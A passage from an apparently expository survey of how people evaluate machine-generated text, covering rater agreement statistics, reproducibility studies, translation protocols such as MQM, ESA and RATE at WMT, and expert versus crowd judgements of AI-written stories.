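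These numbers apply when every judgement is independent, as when each reader sees a different pair of stories. Three readers who judge the same pair will tend to agree, partly because one of the stories is better. If their choices have a correlation of 0.3, the required total rises by a factor of $1 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.6$, to about 1,250 judgements on 418 pairs. If careless raters click at random for a fifth of the answers, A's share falls from 55% to 54%, and the required total rises from 783 judgements to about 1,220.

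None of the 284 papers in Mei's review used a power analysis to choose its sample size.

### Agreement beyond chance

Frequent agreement between two raters doesn't show that they can be trusted, since they can agree often just because one answer is much more common than the other. For example, if two people judge whether each of 100 stories is coherent, and both call nearly all of them coherent, they will agree on most of the stories even if they disagree about which ones are incoherent.

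| | Rater 2: coherent | Rater 2: incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: coherent | 90 | 4 |
| Rater 1: incoherent | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 stories. However, each of them calls 94% of the stories coherent, so they would agree on many even if they answered without reading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. In this case $p_e = 0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.887$, so

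$$\kappa = \frac{0.92-0.887}{1-0.887} \approx 0.29$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The low value makes sense when we look at the bad stories. At least one rater called ten of them incoherent, and they agreed on only two.

If the sample had contained as many incoherent stories as coherent ones, with 46 in each of the agreeing cells and the same eight disagreements, raw agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of texts as well as on the raters, which makes it hard to compare between studies. Mei's team had this problem when it coded papers, where agreement on yes-or-no questions was 81% but kappa was only 0.51.

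Cohen's kappa is for two raters who judge the same items. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing ratings, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole study. In the table above, two ratings of the same story differ 8% of the time and two randomly drawn ratings differ 11.3% of the time, so alpha is also about 0.29. For a five-point scale, researchers often measure disagreement by the squared difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 have a disagreement of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 have a disagreement of 16.

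### Error or taste

Low agreement may mean that raters were careless, that the instructions were unclear, or that people like different things. As Mei and colleagues point out, an agreement score does not distinguish between these causes.

How to interpret disagreement between raters depends partly on the criterion. If a Chinese sentence says that Israel runs the airport's security and the translation says Egypt, a rater who calls the translation accurate has made a mistake. Disagreement about accuracy is therefore mostly a sign of error, and better training should reduce it. But two people can disagree about whether a ghost story is enjoyable without either being wrong, and training them until they agree would just replace their taste with the trainer's.

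A team can separate the causes of disagreement by showing raters some of the same texts again after a delay. Raters who contradict their earlier answers are adding noise, while those who repeat their answers but differ from one another probably have different tastes or interpret the question differently. Asking them to explain a few answers can usually show which. When the differences come from taste, the team should report the spread of ratings and whether particular groups of readers preferred different systems.

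Even experts disagree about what an evaluation measured when the paper reports too little. Howcroft's team had nine researchers label the same ten papers, and their agreement on which criterion each evaluation had measured was low (alpha = 0.12), partly because many of the papers did not state the criterion.

### What published papers leave out

Howcroft and colleagues examined 478 evaluations and found that 279 lacked a definition of the criterion and 311 lacked the question that raters answered. A year earlier, van der Lee and colleagues had found that researchers agreed little on how to evaluate generated text, and that practice varied especially widely in human evaluations.

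Human evaluations are still poorly reported. Mei and colleagues checked papers for 20 details that would help someone repeat or interpret a study, and the median paper included seven. Most papers named the criteria (98%), the sample size (85%) and the number of raters (77%). But only about half included the instructions or justified their choice of criteria, 46% reported agreement between raters, and 29% reported what raters were paid. Mei and colleagues counted any mention of a detail, however brief, so these results probably overstate the quality of reporting. Some details don't apply to every study, but they expect most studies to report 15 or 16.

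Missing details make a human evaluation almost impossible to repeat, so even a sound one can't be checked. In July 2022 Belz and colleagues searched two leading venues and found 177 papers with human evaluations. They set aside those that had no suitable experiment, needed highly specialized raters or would cost more than $2,000 to repeat, which left 116. Fewer than 5% of these could be repeated from public information. The team then wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers and received replies for 39%. Many of those who replied had changed jobs and no longer had the files. The team obtained every detail it needed for experiments from only 15 papers, or 13%.

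### What happens when researchers repeat an evaluation

The same team runs ReproHum, a project in which different laboratories repeat published human evaluations as closely as they can. Setting up the first six revealed flaws in five of them, and Thomson, Reiter and Belz report in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) that they eventually found flaws in every experiment selected. In some cases researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs or dropped participants without a rule, and in others the published numbers didn't match the data. In *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems* (2024), Thomson and Belz trace many such mistakes to work done by hand and recommend automating as much of it as possible.

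The project measures how closely a repeat matches the original using a coefficient of variation, CV\*. This is the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of their mean, with a correction for small samples. The project counts values up to about 10 as good and values above about 30 as poor. The table gives CV\* averaged over systems for the six experiments in the 2025 round, some of which have two repeats.

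| Raters' task | Raters in each study | Pairs of systems in the original order | CV\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most and least informative of four summaries | 7, 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Pick which of two texts is closer in meaning to the input | unknown, 120, 120 | 6 of 6 in both repeats | 4.1 |
| Rate readability from 1 to 5 | 5, 5 | 3 of 3 | 25.9 |
| Rate preservation of meaning from 0 to 100 | 6, 6 | 6 of 15 | 29.9 |
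| Pick the better of two summaries | 4, 4, 4 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 | 33.9 |
| Say whether a definition contains an error | 2, 2 | 1 of 3 | 58.7 |

In the repeat of the readability experiment, every system scored 0.6 to 0.9 points lower, but the order stayed the same. A researcher could rely on that ranking but not on the scores. In the 0-to-100 experiment, the ranking changed too, and the system that scored highest in the original (90) scored lowest in the repeat (46).

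The error-checking experiment produced the two very different totals given above. Under the stricter rule, the three systems had error rates of 16%, 33% and 67% in the original study, and 57%, 51% and 54% in the repeat. Each study used only two people, and the second pair may have had a different idea of what counts as an error. Belz and colleagues had language models do the same task, and the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original study. This favours the original result over the repeat only if models are good at spotting factual errors.

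Across 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025, results reproduced better when raters compared texts with one another than when they scored them one at a time, with an average CV\* of 16.4 against 23.1. Having more raters also helped, and CV\* was below 23 in 13 of the 14 experiments with at least seven. The two least reproducible results came from experiments in which raters had to count something, such as the number of redundant statements in a text.

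This guidance is useful for our imaginary team, though the experiments weren't designed to isolate individual causes. Several of the best comparative studies also had over a hundred raters, and one experiment with only three raters, each choosing from three scores, reproduced very well on all three of its criteria. A reproducible result can still be wrong, because if every laboratory shows raters system A first, they will all find the same false advantage.

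### The datasheet and what a report must state

The Human Evaluation Datasheet is a standard form for recording these details. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) is the latest version and has five sections, which cover the paper and its resources, the systems, the experiment's design, the criteria and the ethics. Researchers fill in the fourth section separately for each criterion. Each question covers one piece of information and has fixed answers where possible, so that readers can compare studies.

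Belz and Thomson recommend completing the Human Evaluation Datasheet before collecting any ratings and publishing it as a preregistration, a dated public record of the plan. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects 20 questions from an earlier version of the datasheet for preregistration. Preregistration makes it harder to change the exclusion rules or the main criterion after seeing the results, but it doesn't improve a bad question.

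Taken together, the datasheet and the surveys suggest that a report should state:

- the systems, their settings, and how the researchers chose the texts and how many they chose;
- the name and definition of each criterion, with the exact question, instructions and possible answers;
- the number of raters, how the researchers recruited, trained and paid them, and their relevant expertise and languages;
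- whether any raters were authors or knew them;
- how many people judged each text, and how many texts each person judged;
- what raters could see, whether they knew the source, and how the researchers set the order;
- the quality checks, the rules for exclusion and how many ratings these removed;
- whether raters could use a language model, and any steps taken to prevent it;
- how the researchers chose the sample size and combined the ratings;
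- agreement between raters, the uncertainty of the results, and where to find the individual ratings.

Much of this can be reported briefly. Mei and colleagues describe most of the essentials of their study, which had five annotators and 37 questions, in one paragraph.

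## How people judge translations

Procedures for judging translations differ in how they weigh a mistake such as naming the wrong country against a clumsy phrase. Most of the procedures used today were developed in connection with WMT, an annual conference where research teams submit translation systems and people judge the output on a shared set of new texts.

### Scores for whole sentences

In the oldest procedures, raters judge a whole sentence at a time. On adequacy and fluency scales, they score each translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy, comparing it with the source or a reference, and again from 1 to 5 for fluency, looking only at the translation. WMT used these scales in its early years. Callison-Burch and colleagues, who ran the 2007 evaluation, found that raters' two scores tended to rise and fall together. Raters seemed to have trouble separating the two qualities.

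WMT then spent several years asking raters to rank translations before it moved to direct assessment. Here the rater sees one translation next to the source or a reference and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well it expresses the meaning. They mark nothing in the text, and the only output is a number. Because some raters are stricter than others, researchers often standardize the scores:

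$$z = \frac{x-\bar{x}_a}{s_a}$$

Here $x$ is the score, and $\bar{x}_a$ and $s_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores from annotator $a$. A 90 from someone who averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes +1, and so does a 70 from someone who averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. Standardizing is fair only if the two annotators saw translations of similar quality. If the first annotator happened to score translations from the best systems, standardizing would unfairly lower those systems' scores.

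### Marking errors with MQM and ESA

A slider score of 70 doesn't tell a developer what went wrong. In MQM, a professional translator reads the translation beside its source, with the surrounding document available, and highlights each error. They give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity, but no overall score. A formula computes that from the marks:

$$\text{MQM score} = 5 \times \text{major errors} + 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

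Lower scores are better. The version common in research also counts a minor punctuation error as 0.1 and a passage that isn't a translation at all as 25.

ESA leaves out the categories. Annotators mark each error as minor (style, grammar or word choice could be better) or major (the meaning changes significantly or is hard to understand), and use a special tag for missing content. They then score the segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100. In the guidelines, 33 means flawed, 66 means good with small issues, and 100 means perfect. Researchers rank systems by these scores, not by the marks, which are mainly there to make annotators look for errors before scoring.

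Suppose a system translates the Chinese sentence about Israel and airport security as "Egypt is responsible for a security at this airport". An MQM annotator would mark "Egypt" as a major mistranslation and "a" as a minor grammar error, for a score of 5 + 1 = 6. An ESA annotator would mark the same two words and might then give the sentence 30, because a reader would think the wrong country was responsible. Another ESA annotator might give it 50, because everything else is right.

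An accurate but clumsy translation with six minor errors also has an MQM score of 6, but an ESA annotator could easily give it 65, because ESA lets annotators decide how much a major error matters, whereas MQM fixes the penalty in advance. MQM scores also depend on length, because they are sums. A score of 6 is terrible for a sentence of nine words but might be respectable for a paragraph of a hundred, so MQM averages are comparable only between systems that translated the same segments.

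### Several translations on one screen

Both methods normally show one translation at a time, so an annotator may miss an error that would be obvious next to a better version. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. They mark minor and major errors in each, score every segment from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and can change earlier answers. The guidelines describe five score bands, from "not acceptable" (0–20) to "very good" (85–100). As in ordinary ESA, each translation gets an absolute score, so researchers can average the scores without a model that converts wins and losses into ratings.

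The team had professional translators judge translations from English into Japanese and tested its changes one at a time. When annotators saw a single translation on the screen, the new guidelines and interface alone reduced the average difference between two annotators' scores from 15.9 to 13.4 points but increased the time per segment from 151 to 167 seconds. In a larger test with ten sources of translations, showing three translations together instead of one cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the difference between annotators from 20 to 17 points, while adding a fourth brought no further improvement.

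Annotators also marked fewer errors per segment with three translations on the screen (1.5) than with one (1.9), so part of the time saved may come from less thorough reading. A translation's score also depended slightly on the others shown with it, and was about half a point lower on average when they were stronger. Choosing at random which translations appear together spreads this effect across systems.

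### Microsoft's claim of human parity

The importance of the set-up became clear in 2018, when Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers used direct assessment to score translations of a WMT news test, one sentence at a time. Microsoft's best systems scored about the same as professional translations and significantly better than translations by non-professionals.

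A weakness of the definition is that anything that hides a real difference, such as inattentive raters or missing context, makes parity easier to reach. Two groups replied within months, each changing parts of the set-up to see whether the result still held.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's machine translation and a human translation. Some saw isolated sentences and others saw whole documents. On adequacy, those who saw isolated sentences chose the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41%, which was not a significant difference. Those who saw whole documents chose the machine translation 37% of the time and significantly preferred the human one. On fluency, raters preferred the human translation in both conditions. A machine that translates each sentence separately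 may translate the same name in two different ways, and a rater who sees only one of the sentences can't notice the inconsistency.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English. Such text is usually easier to translate than text originally written in Chinese. When the researchers kept only the sentences originally written in Chinese, raters judged the human translations better than the machine translations. Professional translators saw a larger difference in quality between the two than non-experts did.

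Neither reply showed that Microsoft had miscalculated. Its system did reach parity when raters who weren't professional translators judged isolated sentences, many of them unusually easy. But someone who needs a newspaper article translated reads the whole article, which was usually written in the source language rather than translated into it. WMT has since changed its practice accordingly, and in 2025 it gave annotators whole documents and used only texts originally written in the source language.

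### What professional annotators notice

For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-annotate WMT 2020 output using MQM and full documents. The professionals rated every human translation above every machine system, whereas the original WMT ratings had placed some machine systems above some of the human translations. From English into German, the three human versions averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 error points per segment, and the best machine system averaged 2.02. The ranking of the machine systems also changed. Because the study changed both the raters and the protocol, it doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

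*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) introduces RATE, a protocol for evaluating systems close to human level, whose remaining errors are often subtle. The annotator sees all the translations of a segment together, highlights errors and sorts them into ten categories, four for meaning (such as omission) and six for form (such as grammar), with an eleventh for exceptional cases. Severity runs from 1, for something even a native speaker might overlook, to 5, for a critical error. The annotator then gives separate scores from 1 to 100 for accuracy and fluency. The RATE score is the sum of the severities. The airport sentence might get 5 for "Egypt" and 2 for the stray article, giving a RATE score of 7, with 35 for accuracy and 85 for fluency.

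The team tried RATE on English–Russian translations from WMT 2024, using one human translation and the output of seven of the best machine systems. The team compared three sets of annotations.

| Annotators and protocol | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house bilingual staff, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| 13 professional translators, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

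The first two groups used nearly the same protocol, but the second marked five times as many errors, so who the annotators are and how long they take can matter more than the protocol. More marks don't necessarily mean more real errors, though. The professional translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found but only 65% of those that the in-house staff had found, so even careful annotators disagree about what counts as an error.

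The separate scores revealed a difference that a single number would have hidden.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 76.5 |

Two machines were more accurate than the human translation, but no machine was as fluent. Whether the best machine had reached parity depends on how much weight a reader gives to each quality. Existing protocols give more weight to accuracy. ESA's guidelines have emphasized meaning, and MQM scores depend mostly on major errors, most of which are errors of accuracy. Popov and colleagues studied only one language pair and one human translation, so their result doesn't show that machines are generally more accurate than human translators. A more careful translator might have scored highest on both accuracy and fluency.

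### Harder texts at WMT25

WMT's 2025 evaluation covered many more languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 language pairs and 60 systems, of which participants submitted 36 and the organizers added 24. People judged the output for about half of the pairs, using MQM for two of them and ESA for the others.

Good systems had begun to score close together near the top of the scale, so the organizers looked for harder texts. They estimated each document's difficulty with a model trained to predict translation quality from the source alone, and kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and video clips. For human evaluation, they chose the half of this material on which the systems' translations differed most. Two people annotated each segment. The annotators ranged from professional translators to linguistics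 students, and they took from 23 seconds per segment for Ukrainian to 101 for Italian.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 language pairs. Translations were ranked in groups, and a statistical test couldn't reliably separate the members of a group. The professional human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs, and fell to the third group for Czech and Russian and the fourth for Serbian. But for Icelandic, the human translation was alone at the top, 20 points ahead of Gemini. Different agencies produced the human translations, so some of this variation probably reflects the agencies as well as the machines. "Human level" is therefore a different standard in each language, and it can be low if the translator rushed the work.

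Even for one language pair, a human translation's rank can depend on the evaluation. WMT25's annotators put the human translation from English into Japanese alone in first place. When Zouhar and colleagues tested contrastive ESA on news, social media and video from the same test set, a professional human translation came third out of ten, behind Gemini and a system called Algharb, when annotators saw three translations at once. It came fifth when they saw one at a time. The annotators, guidelines and selection of texts all differed from WMT25's, so contrastive ESA isn't necessarily the cause. First and third place are also hard to tell apart in the three-translation version, because less than two points separated the top three, while two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average.

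WMT25 also included fiction. The English text was the first two chapters of an amateur story from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, and the Japanese texts came from two stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō, published in 1938 and 1942. Fiction got the highest scores, which surprised the organizers. The table shows the best system's ESA score for some of the translations from English.

| Into | Fiction | News | Social media | Speech |
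|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 98.3 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 83.7 |
| Estonian | 96.8 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 71.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.4 | 88.4 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Japanese | 98.4 | 88.9 | 92.1 | 86.3 |
| Russian | 94.8 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 77.0 |

The scores for stories are weak evidence that machines have nearly mastered literary translation. The organizers selected the hardest texts of the other kinds, but they had too few stories to do the same. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that an annotator who looks for errors may give a high score to a translation that has no errors but loses the author's voice. Speech scored low partly because many systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes.

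### Contrastive evaluation at WMT26

The next WMT, in Budapest in October 2026, adopted contrastive ESA. Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme gives the findings paper the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Dynamic" refers to how the organizers chose what to annotate. In 2025 they used automatic metrics to decide which systems people would judge. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every submission except broken ones, across 23 language pairs, and to sample weaker systems less and less as the evaluation went on. Annotators therefore spend more of their time on close contests, but systems get scores on different texts, so their plain averages aren't strictly comparable.

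Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, analysed the human scores that WMT released, which contain over 100,000 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors. Across the 16 language pairs they studied, human translation from scratch had the highest average score among 44 entries. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's output, ranked either eighth or second, depending on how they averaged the scores.

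System rankings can change depending on whether scores are averaged over segments or over documents, because documents differ in how many segments they contain. Suppose a system scores 90 on each of the 37 segments of a software document and 60 on a video transcript that counts as one segment. Its average is 89.2 over segments but 75 over documents. Averaging over segments therefore favours systems that are good at software, while averaging over documents favours those that are good at speech. Neither method is wrong, but when the choice changes the ranking substantially, it needs a stated reason.

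Human translation's first place is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because human versions existed for only six of the 16 pairs and the entries' scores came from different texts. Kanojia and colleagues used identical segments to compare human translation from scratch with their own entry, machine translations that they had selected mostly by an automatic metric. The human translations scored 83.7 and their entry scored 78.0. For speech alone, the gap was 14 points. Their entry was weaker than the best machine systems, so this comparison doesn't show whether human translation still beats those systems.

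Annotators marked 1.22 errors per segment in translations from scratch, of which 0.30 were major, and 0.81 in post-edited ones, of which 0.36 were major. With MQM's weights, that is about 2.4 points for translation from scratch and 2.3 for post-editing, which would put post-editing slightly ahead, but the annotators' own scores favoured translation from scratch. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge ranked post-edited translations far higher, with an average rank of 1.3 against 13.3 for translations from scratch, possibly because it gives better ranks to translations that stay close to the structure of the source.

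Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who created the Last Translation Benchmark, describe another limitation of scores from 0 to 100. A score of 90 may not mean the same thing from one year to the next, so researchers who want to compare a new system with old ones have to pay people to judge the old ones again. The benchmark instead attaches specific rules to each of 3,456 difficult inputs. For the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", the rule is that the Czech word for "nurses" must not imply that they are female. Three leading systems used a word for women. People can agree much more easily on whether a translation passes than on whether it deserves 70 or 80. The rules may not cover every aspect of quality, though, and people chose the inputs because systems fail on them, so the pass rate is a poor guide to how well a system handles ordinary text.

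### Literary translation

An annotator may find no errors to mark in a flat translation of a novel, but may mark one where a good translator has replaced a pun with a different joke, because the meaning changed. Researchers have therefore tested whether the usual evaluation methods can recognize a good literary translation.

Karpinska and Iyyer (2023), in *Large Language Models Effectively Leverage Document-level Context for Literary Translation, but Critical Errors Persist*, asked translators both to mark errors and to choose the better of two translations. GPT-3.5 had translated passages from published fiction in 18 language pairs, either a whole paragraph at a time or sentence by sentence. The two methods of judging agreed. Translators preferred the whole-paragraph versions, which also had fewer mistranslations, grammar errors and inconsistencies of style. But these versions sometimes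 left out content, and the researchers concluded that a human translator was still needed to preserve the author's voice.

Telling a published human translation from a machine's is a harder test for annotators. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, collected more than 2,000 paragraph translations in four language pairs, by human translators and nine machine systems. Students using MQM rated nearly 60% of the human translations no better than the machine versions. With best–worst scaling, people judged the human translation better 80–100% of the time. More experienced evaluators did better than students.

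Both results depend on the assumption that the published translation was better. That is reasonable for books that went through an editor, but the test cannot confirm it. If the assumption holds, the students could tell which version was better, but not when they had to justify the judgement error by error. The machine translations were more literal and less varied than the human ones, and literalness rarely produces an error that can be marked.

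Translators and students also read differently from people who pick up a novel for pleasure. Ferstler and colleagues (2026) studied readers and state their finding in the title, *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations*. A translation can thus be acceptable to readers and still lose a direct comparison. For literature, it would be reasonable to have experienced readers compare long passages as a whole, and to mark errors separately to catch omissions and mistranslations that a reader without the source would miss.

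## How people judge stories

A story has no source text to check it against, so a rater can't always tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. If the heroine's sister vanishes after the first page, the writer may have forgotten her or may have wanted readers to notice her absence.

The qualities that raters look for can also conflict. A plot is coherent but easy to predict when each event follows plainly from the last, while a twist may surprise readers only because nothing prepared them for it. A character who always behaves sensibly may win readers' sympathy but leave the plot little room to develop. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) recommend measuring attributes separately rather than looking for a single benchmark of narrative quality. Someone must still decide how much each attribute counts, and readers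 differ about that.

### Crowdworkers and teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested whether the choice of raters matters. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a story by a forum user, and had a version of GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each one from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Three English teachers later did the same task.

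Each table cell gives the average for human stories, followed by the average for GPT-2's stories. The ranges in the first row come from three groups of workers who rated the same human stories on different days.

| Raters | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92–4.11, 3.82 | 3.46–3.71, 3.44 | 3.37–3.73, 3.42 |
| Workers who saw both kinds side by side | 3.83, 3.39 | 3.49, 2.70 | 3.48, 2.99 |
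| Teachers | 4.38, 3.73 | 3.82, 2.54 | 3.69, 2.96 |

The researchers thought GPT-2's stories were obviously worse than the human ones, but workers who saw only GPT-2 stories gave scores similar to those from workers who saw only human stories. When workers saw the two side by side, GPT-2's scores dropped and the human scores changed little. Workers who see only incoherent stories may become more generous. Grammar scores were nearly equal in every comparison because GPT-2 rarely made grammatical mistakes.

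The teachers distinguished the two kinds of story even though they rated them a week apart and didn't know a machine had written the second set. Expertise may not be the only reason. The same three teachers rated all 400 stories, while each experiment used different workers, so only the teachers could compare the second set with the first. The teachers also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, but most workers rated only one or two.

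Many workers hardly read the stories. About 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, and one prolific worker typically spent 13 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 on GPT-2's. They spent longer on GPT-2's partly because they kept trying to work out what the author had meant. The teachers read more carefully and did not cost much more, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144 for the workers.

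Even so, the teachers often disagreed. Two of them met to discuss 60 of their largest disagreements about grammar, coherence and relevance. In about 20% of these cases, a teacher contradicted their own earlier rating, and by the end the two agreed on 80% of the cases. The researchers left out likability because it is a matter of taste. The teachers liked the human stories more than GPT-2's on average, but their agreement on which stories were likable was no better than chance (alpha was −0.01 for human stories and −0.07 for GPT-2's). Three raters may therefore be enough to show that one set of stories is more enjoyable than another, but not to identify the most enjoyable story.

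### Guessing who wrote a story

Another way to evaluate a story generator is to ask whether readers can tell its output from human writing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed 780 Mechanical Turk workers five texts each and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. The stories all began "Once upon a time" and stopped at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words. Workers guessed correctly for 62% of stories when the machine was GPT-2, but for 48% when it was GPT-3, a larger model from 2020. Random guessing would give 50%.

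The workers' explanations suggest why. They mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content, even though GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine. Many assumed that a machine couldn't write about human feelings, such as a pirate's wish to be at home with his family, but GPT-3 had come up with that wish.

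The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training with new workers. One group read advice about what to look for, another practised on three texts and saw the answers, and a third practised on pairs of human and machine texts. Their accuracy on stories was 50%, 57% and 56% respectively. Across stories, news articles and recipes, only the group that practised on single texts did significantly better than untrained workers, at 55%. These workers paid more attention to content, which made up half of their comments compared with a quarter before.

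An accuracy of 50% doesn't mean that GPT-3's stories were good. The human stories were ordinary forum posts that nobody had selected for quality, and 100 words is too short for a plot to become incoherent. A reader may also correctly identify a machine's story and still enjoy it.

### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, used much longer stories and professional readers. They adapted the Torrance test, a well-known psychological test of creative thinking, to judge finished stories. Eight writers and writing teachers suggested 126 ways to measure creativity in fiction, and the researchers grouped these into 14 yes-or-no questions.

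They then chose 12 stories published in *The New Yorker* and reduced each to a one-sentence plot. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every plot, which made 48 stories including the originals, averaging 1,400 words. The models tended to write stories that were too short, so the researchers had them expand their stories in up to 20 rounds, until the lengths roughly matched those of the originals.

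Ten new experts judged the stories: lecturers and professors of creative writing, literary agents, and writers with a master's degree in the subject. An expert read the four stories that shared a plot, without knowing who had written them, and answered all 14 questions about each story, giving a written reason for each answer. Each set of four took two hours or more. Three experts judged every story, so each percentage below comes from 36 answers.

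| Question | New Yorker | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts form a satisfying whole? | 92% | 56% | 33% | 22% | 0.27 |
| Is the pacing right? | 94% | 61% | 53% | 8% | 0.39 |
| Do scenes and summary balance? | 92% | 58% | 50% | 8% | 0.27 |
| Is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? | 89% | 14% | 36% | 6% | 0.37 |
| Does the story earn its ending? | 92% | 33% | 19% | 8% | 0.48 |
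| Do inner life and outward action balance? | 92% | 36% | 19% | 17% | 0.32 |
| Are varied viewpoints convincing, even unlikeable ones? | 72% | 19% | 17% | 8% | 0.44 |
| Are the turns both surprising and appropriate? | 89% | 31% | 19% | 11% | 0.39 |
| Is the form original? | 64% | 0% | 8% | 3% | 0.41 |
| Is it free of clichés? | 92% | 19% | 44% | 3% | 0.40 |
| Would an average reader gain an original idea? | 75% | 11% | 19% | 0% | 0.66 |
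| Is the world believable to the senses? | 94% | 58% | 42% | 17% | 0.33 |
| Is each character as complex as the story needs? | 61% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 0.31 |
| Is there meaning below the surface? | 89% | 6% | 11% | 3% | 0.66 |
| Average | 85% | 30% | 28% | 9% | 0.41 |

The professional stories passed about 12 of the 14 tests on average, and the machine stories passed between one and four. Experts ranked the professional story first 89% of the time. The largest gap was in subtext, and the models did best on pacing and on balancing scenes with summary. No test was essential to a good story, since the professional stories failed the test on characters more than a third of the time.

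Experts agreed moderately on individual tests, with an average kappa of 0.41, and more closely on the number of tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69, so Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend using all 14 tests together. However, much of that correlation could come from the gap between professional and machine stories. The correlation would still be 0.69 if experts agreed only on the typical score for each of the four sources, and their scores for stories from the same source varied independently with a standard deviation of 2.7 tests. So the total may be much less reliable for comparing two good stories.

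The comparison also favoured the professionals. The magazine's editors had already accepted their stories, while the models had to write a story from someone else's plot and then lengthen it. The writers who proposed the questions had refined them on a sample story from *The New Yorker*, so that magazine's kind of fiction may score higher on the tests than a good thriller would. But the gap for the 2023 models was so large that these advantages are unlikely to explain all of it.

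### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that preferences between human and AI writing depended on who was reading and how the model was trained. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages and a detailed description of what should happen in the excerpt.

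The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, used a model to describe the content of each, and trained GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the passages. They left out the passages that the writers had to imitate.

The trained writers and 516 general readers with college degrees judged pairs of human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own excerpts. One task was to choose the better-written excerpt, and the other was to choose the one closer to the author's style. The table shows how often readers chose the machine excerpt. The figures for prompted models are approximate because they are calculated from the published odds ratios.

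| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

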